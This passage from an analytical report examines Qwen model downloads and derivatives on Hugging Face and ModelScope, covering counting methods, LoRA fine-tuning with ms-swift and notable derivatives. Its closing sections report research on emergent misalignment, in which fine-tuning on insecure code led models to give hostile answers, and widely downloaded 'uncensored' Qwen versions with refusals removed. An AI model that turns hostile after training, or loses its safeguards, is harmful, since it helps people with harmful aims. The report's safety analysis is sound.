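We can't tell from the subtraction how much of the remainder came from ModelScope. Some of it may have come from Ollama or other sites that host copies. Alibaba may also have counted downloads of models that other people made from Qwen, many of which are on Hugging Face. If so, part of the remainder would be due to a broader definition of a Qwen model rather than to downloads from other hubs.

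### Comparing the same model on both hubs

None of these reports splits the three billion downloads by hub. A more direct test would be to compare the download counts that ModelScope and Hugging Face show for a few Qwen models on the same day.

Hugging Face keeps two download counts for each model, one for the last 30 days and one for all time, and a program has to request the all-time count specifically. Comparing ModelScope's all-time count with Hugging Face's 30-day count would make ModelScope's share of downloads look far larger than it is. Recording both hubs' all-time counts twice, a month apart, would give each hub's downloads for that month, although a correction like the one in June could still distort the result.

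Automated tests probably add far more to Hugging Face's download count for Qwen3-0.6B than to ModelScope's, because Hugging Face is the usual default. Few people would use Qwen3-235B-A22B in a routine test. If ModelScope had a much larger share of downloads for the 235B model than for the 0.6B, this would suggest that automated traffic accounts for a good part of Hugging Face's lead.

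## What has been built on Qwen, and how much of it is on ModelScope?

Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models in August 2026, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. ModelScope is probably too small to hold most of the rest. A looser definition of "derivative" explains more of the gap than ModelScope does.

### How a derivative is made

Developers can use ms-swift, ModelScope's free training toolkit, to adapt Qwen models to specific tasks. For example, a hospital that wants Qwen3-8B to write discharge letters the way its doctors do could train it on a few thousand sets of case notes, each paired with the finished letter. ModelScope lists more than 600 language models that ms-swift can train, plus over 300 that also handle images or other media.

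The toolkit puts each example into the layout the model expects, with markers that show where the request ends and the answer begins. Then ms-swift adjusts the parameters to make the doctors' wording more likely. (It also supports training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.)

Adjusting all eight billion parameters takes a lot of expensive hardware, so many people train an adapter instead. LoRA, the usual method, leaves each large matrix of parameters W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses W + sBA in place of W, where s is a fixed scaling number. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million values. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 values, or 0.4% as many. The adapter file is small, but it works only with the parent model. The hospital can publish the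 adapter alone or merge it into a full copy of Qwen3-8B.

By default, ms-swift downloads models from ModelScope and uploads them there. The setting `--use_hf true` switches both to Hugging Face.

On Hugging Face, a derivative's page can carry a tag naming its parent, such as `base_model:Qwen/Qwen3-8B`. The tag's accuracy depends on the information the uploader supplies. Some training software fills it in automatically from the location where it loaded the parent, and if that was a local folder, the software may record the folder's name. A count by parent can therefore easily miss a model that someone trained from a ModelScope copy of Qwen and posted on Hugging Face.

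### What to count

The hospital's single training run could produce several derivatives. The hospital might post the adapter and the merged model, and someone else might post two copies repackaged for home computers, one in GGUF and one in MLX, a format for Apple machines. A count of everything descended from Qwen3-8B would include all four.

Lambert and Brand would count two at most, or none if nobody but the hospital wanted its model. They use the parent tag, but count only models that have more than five lifetime downloads and whose parent is on their list of tracked models. They also exclude GGUF and MLX copies.

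They use this method to measure shares of new derivatives. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Meta's was 11%. They date Qwen's lead to June 2024, but attribute most of that month's spike to spam that got past their filter. Qwen's share has stayed at 40% or more since May 2025, which is much better evidence of its lead.

Hugging Face's totals are less selective. Its March review of open-source AI reported more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, and over 200,000 when it included every model that tags Qwen (Hugging Face, 2026). The review didn't define what counts as tagging Qwen, but some of the additional models probably qualified through the architecture label that Hugging Face adds automatically, even if their makers never named a parent model.

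The August figure of 151,448 comes from Hugging Face's next report, which the analyst firm Constellation Research quotes at length. Google had 82,506 derivatives. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta, so Meta had about 58,000. Qwen still had slightly more than Google and Meta combined.

The third-largest source of derivatives in that report was Unsloth, an account that republishes other developers' models in forms that are easier to run or train. Unsloth's presence in the ranking suggests that Hugging Face credits a derivative to its immediate parent. If so, a fine-tune of Unsloth's copy of Qwen would count toward Unsloth's total, and 151,448 would undercount the models descended from Qwen.

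| 2026 | Hugging Face, by parent | Hugging Face, any Qwen tag | Alibaba or ModelScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | | | 180,000 |
| March | over 113,000 | over 200,000 | |
| April | | | over 200,000 |
| August | 151,448 | | over 300,000 |
| November | | | over 330,000 |

Hugging Face's March report gave a total of 113,000 Qwen derivatives, and its August report gave 151,448. The August report put growth at roughly 180 to 210 new derivatives a day. At that rate, the increase would take six or seven months, not the five between the reports, so the March report probably used data from around January.

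The April figure comes from *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the English edition of ModelScope's report on open-source AI. The April figure matches Hugging Face's looser count from March. The August figure comes from the emailed statement that Rai reported.

The November figure is less well supported. ITBear's *阿里把千问"开"出 470 款模型，蔡崇信：开源才是 AI 普及的钥匙* (2026) attributes the 330,000 to a speech by Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, at a conference in Wuzhen on 3 November. *蔡崇信最新发声：模型开源才能创造可持续、普惠的时代智能* (胡, 2026) reports the same speech's totals for Qwen models and downloads, but not for derivatives.

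### Could ModelScope supply the difference?

TNW compared Alibaba's figure of 300,000 models with Hugging Face's 151,448 and pointed out that Hugging Face can't count models published elsewhere, including on ModelScope. The difference is about 148,600 models.

ModelScope's catalogue held about 170,000 models from all developers in March. GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026), citing Alibaba Cloud, reported that the catalogue had grown by 100,000 models since 30 June 2025, or about 375 a day. A ModelScope bulletin from mid-2025 announced 2,662 new models, which is 380 a day if the bulletin was weekly. At either rate, the catalogue would have reached about 225,000 models by mid-August.

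The latest published figure is lower. *China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem Fuels Global Innovation* (廖, 2026) gave "more than 120,000" models in November, alongside an up-to-date figure of 33 million developers. ModelScope may have deleted many models or changed what it counts, but it seems just as likely that a press pack included an old number.

| Size of ModelScope's catalogue | Share that would have to be Qwen derivatives missing from Hugging Face's count |
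|---|---|
| 225,000 (steady growth to August) | 66% |
| 170,000 (no growth since March) | 87% |
| 120,000 (廖) | over 100% |

Even 66% is hard to believe, because the catalogue includes original models from Qwen's competitors, speech and image models, and adapters for making AI art. Many of its models are also on Hugging Face. The training toolkit ms-swift's documentation page, *支持的模型和数据集*, has separate columns for models' ModelScope and Hugging Face identifiers. The owner's name sometimes differs between the two, because ModelScope runs accounts such as `AI-ModelScope` that copy popular models from elsewhere.

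Qwen derivatives, counted by parent tag, make up less than 8% of the models on Hugging Face. Even if their share on ModelScope were 20%, the site would have about 45,000 of them, including duplicates, less than a third of the number needed to fill the gap.

The looser tag explains Alibaba's total better. In March it gave about 1.77 times as many models as the parent tag. If that ratio still held in August, Hugging Face alone would have had about 268,000 models tagging Qwen, and Alibaba would have needed only about 32,000 from elsewhere. ModelScope could plausibly have that many. This is a guess about how Alibaba counted, since it hasn't published its method and the ratio may have changed.

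Alibaba's count of Qwen derivatives grew suspiciously fast between April and August. It rose by 100,000, or at least 600 a day. That is more than the combined growth in models tagged with a Qwen parent on Hugging Face and in all models on ModelScope. Either the April figure was well out of date or Alibaba started counting more kinds of model.

None of these totals measures use very well. About half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for nearly half of all downloads.

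### Some of the models

The best-known Qwen derivatives came from a competitor, DeepSeek. In January 2025 it used its large reasoning model, R1, to generate about 800,000 worked answers, then fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models on them, a process called distillation. R1 itself did not come from Qwen, though Dai and colleagues could give that impression when they write that DeepSeek uses Qwen as its "core distillation foundation".

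*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the distilled 32B model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and the 7B model 55.5%. Qwen's own reasoning model of the time, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved 50%. DeepSeek also trained a 32B Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, and it solved 47%. At that size, training on a stronger model's answers worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek posted the distilled models on both ModelScope and Hugging Face.

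AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes Sea-Lion, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on models from Google and Meta. In late 2025 it released one based on Qwen3-32B, which it had trained further on more than 100 billion tokens of text from the region. It reported that the model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, its own test of Southeast Asian languages. The ranking is therefore better evidence of progress on the programme's goals than of general ability. AI Singapore directs users to Hugging Face.

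HuatuoGPT-o1 is a family of medical models from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) turned difficult medical exam questions into 40,000 open-ended problems with checkable answers, and used them to train the models to reason through a case and correct themselves. The 7B and 72B versions, which work in Chinese and English, are built on Qwen2.5. The team emphasised a gain of 8.5 points across medical tests, but that was for an 8B version built on Meta's Llama, so it is weak evidence of how much the Qwen versions improved. Here too, the developers link to Hugging Face, although they are in mainland China.

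Dai and colleagues also mention a national reasoning model in the United Arab Emirates, presumably K2 Think, which a university in Abu Dhabi and the company G42 built on Qwen2.5-32B. Its makers reported a score of about 91% on AIME 2024. Researchers at ETH Zurich then found that its training data contained some of the problems from other tests the makers had used, which is a reason to distrust the scores reported for those tests.

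According to 廖, Tsai said in Wuzhen that a Ugandan nonprofit had used Qwen to build models covering 68 African languages. Tsai gave no measure of how well the models work in any of them, and for smaller languages there may be no good test.

DeepSeek's models are the clearest case here of a maker posting its own major Qwen derivative on ModelScope. Other users may well have uploaded copies of the rest, since anyone can do so.

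### Inherited flaws and removed refusals

A derivative starts with nearly everything its parent model learned, including behaviour the derivative's developers might not want. Qwen models tend to refuse or deflect questions about subjects sensitive in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Training put this behaviour into the weights, so running the model outside China doesn't remove it. A team that fine-tunes Qwen to translate Luganda or summarise medical notes would have little reason to test for it.

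Fine-tuning can also add faults. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. Some then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, which a developer who tested only the new skill would have missed. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but a 32B Qwen coding model showed it too.

Other makers deliberately remove safeguards, publishing versions of Qwen's chat models altered to stop refusing some dangerous requests that the originals refuse. In August 2026, Hugging Face listed 2.39 million downloads for one version of a 35B Qwen3.6 model advertised as "uncensored". That is more than half the all-time total that the official Qwen3-235B-A22B had reached by May. Some of those users presumably want to write violent fiction or ask about Chinese politics, but the same change also helps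 people with harmful aims.

Alibaba can't recall existing copies of Qwen or the derivatives made from them. If it fixed a fault in the next Qwen, those models would still have it.

### Does openness make the models safer?

Dai and colleagues argue that it does, because thousands of outsiders can find faults that the developer missed. One of their examples doesn't fit this argument well. After DeepSeek released R1, the security company Wiz found that a DeepSeek database was exposing internal data. The problem was a badly secured server, which a company with closed models could also have had.

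Their more relevant example is HiddenLayer, a firm that tested R1 itself and found weaknesses in how it handled attacks and hidden reasoning. They also cite OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent whose developers quickly patched the faults its users found. But OpenClaw is a program, so its users can install an update, and there is no equivalent update for a fine-tune of last year's Qwen.

Research on Qwen supports part of ModelScope's case. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used Qwen models as small as 0.5B to reproduce the effect that Betley's team had found, so studying it now takes much less compute. Researchers also need a model's weights to study what happens inside it. But Dai and colleagues go too far when they credit open-source AI with full disclosure of training data, because Alibaba doesn't publish Qwen's.

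Finding a fault also doesn't stop people from using it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data from the start. The resulting models resisted extensive later attempts to teach them the subject. This is promising for future open models, but only the original developer can filter the data this way, and filtering can't help with Qwen models already released.

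ModelScope also argues that a hub spreads safety tools. It offers automated safety tests and guardrail models, which check requests and answers for harmful content, and Dai and colleagues count more than 10,000 technical discussions on the site each month. Careful developers will find these resources useful, but somebody who has deliberately removed a model's refusals can ignore them. In ModelScope's survey, only 6.9% of respondents said they build applications for safety governance.

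Optional tools are different from moderation, in which the hub decides what may stay up. ModelScope gets about 375 new models a day, so its staff could hardly test each one properly by hand. Automatic scans can catch malicious code in the files, but finding out how a model behaves requires running it.

Chinese law requires platforms to remove prohibited content when they find it, including some political speech as well as pornography and fraud. ModelScope therefore has a legal reason to object to a Qwen derivative that answers questions about Tiananmen freely, even though users elsewhere might think the derivative fixes a flaw in Qwen. If ModelScope removed it, anyone who already had the files could still post them on Hugging Face.
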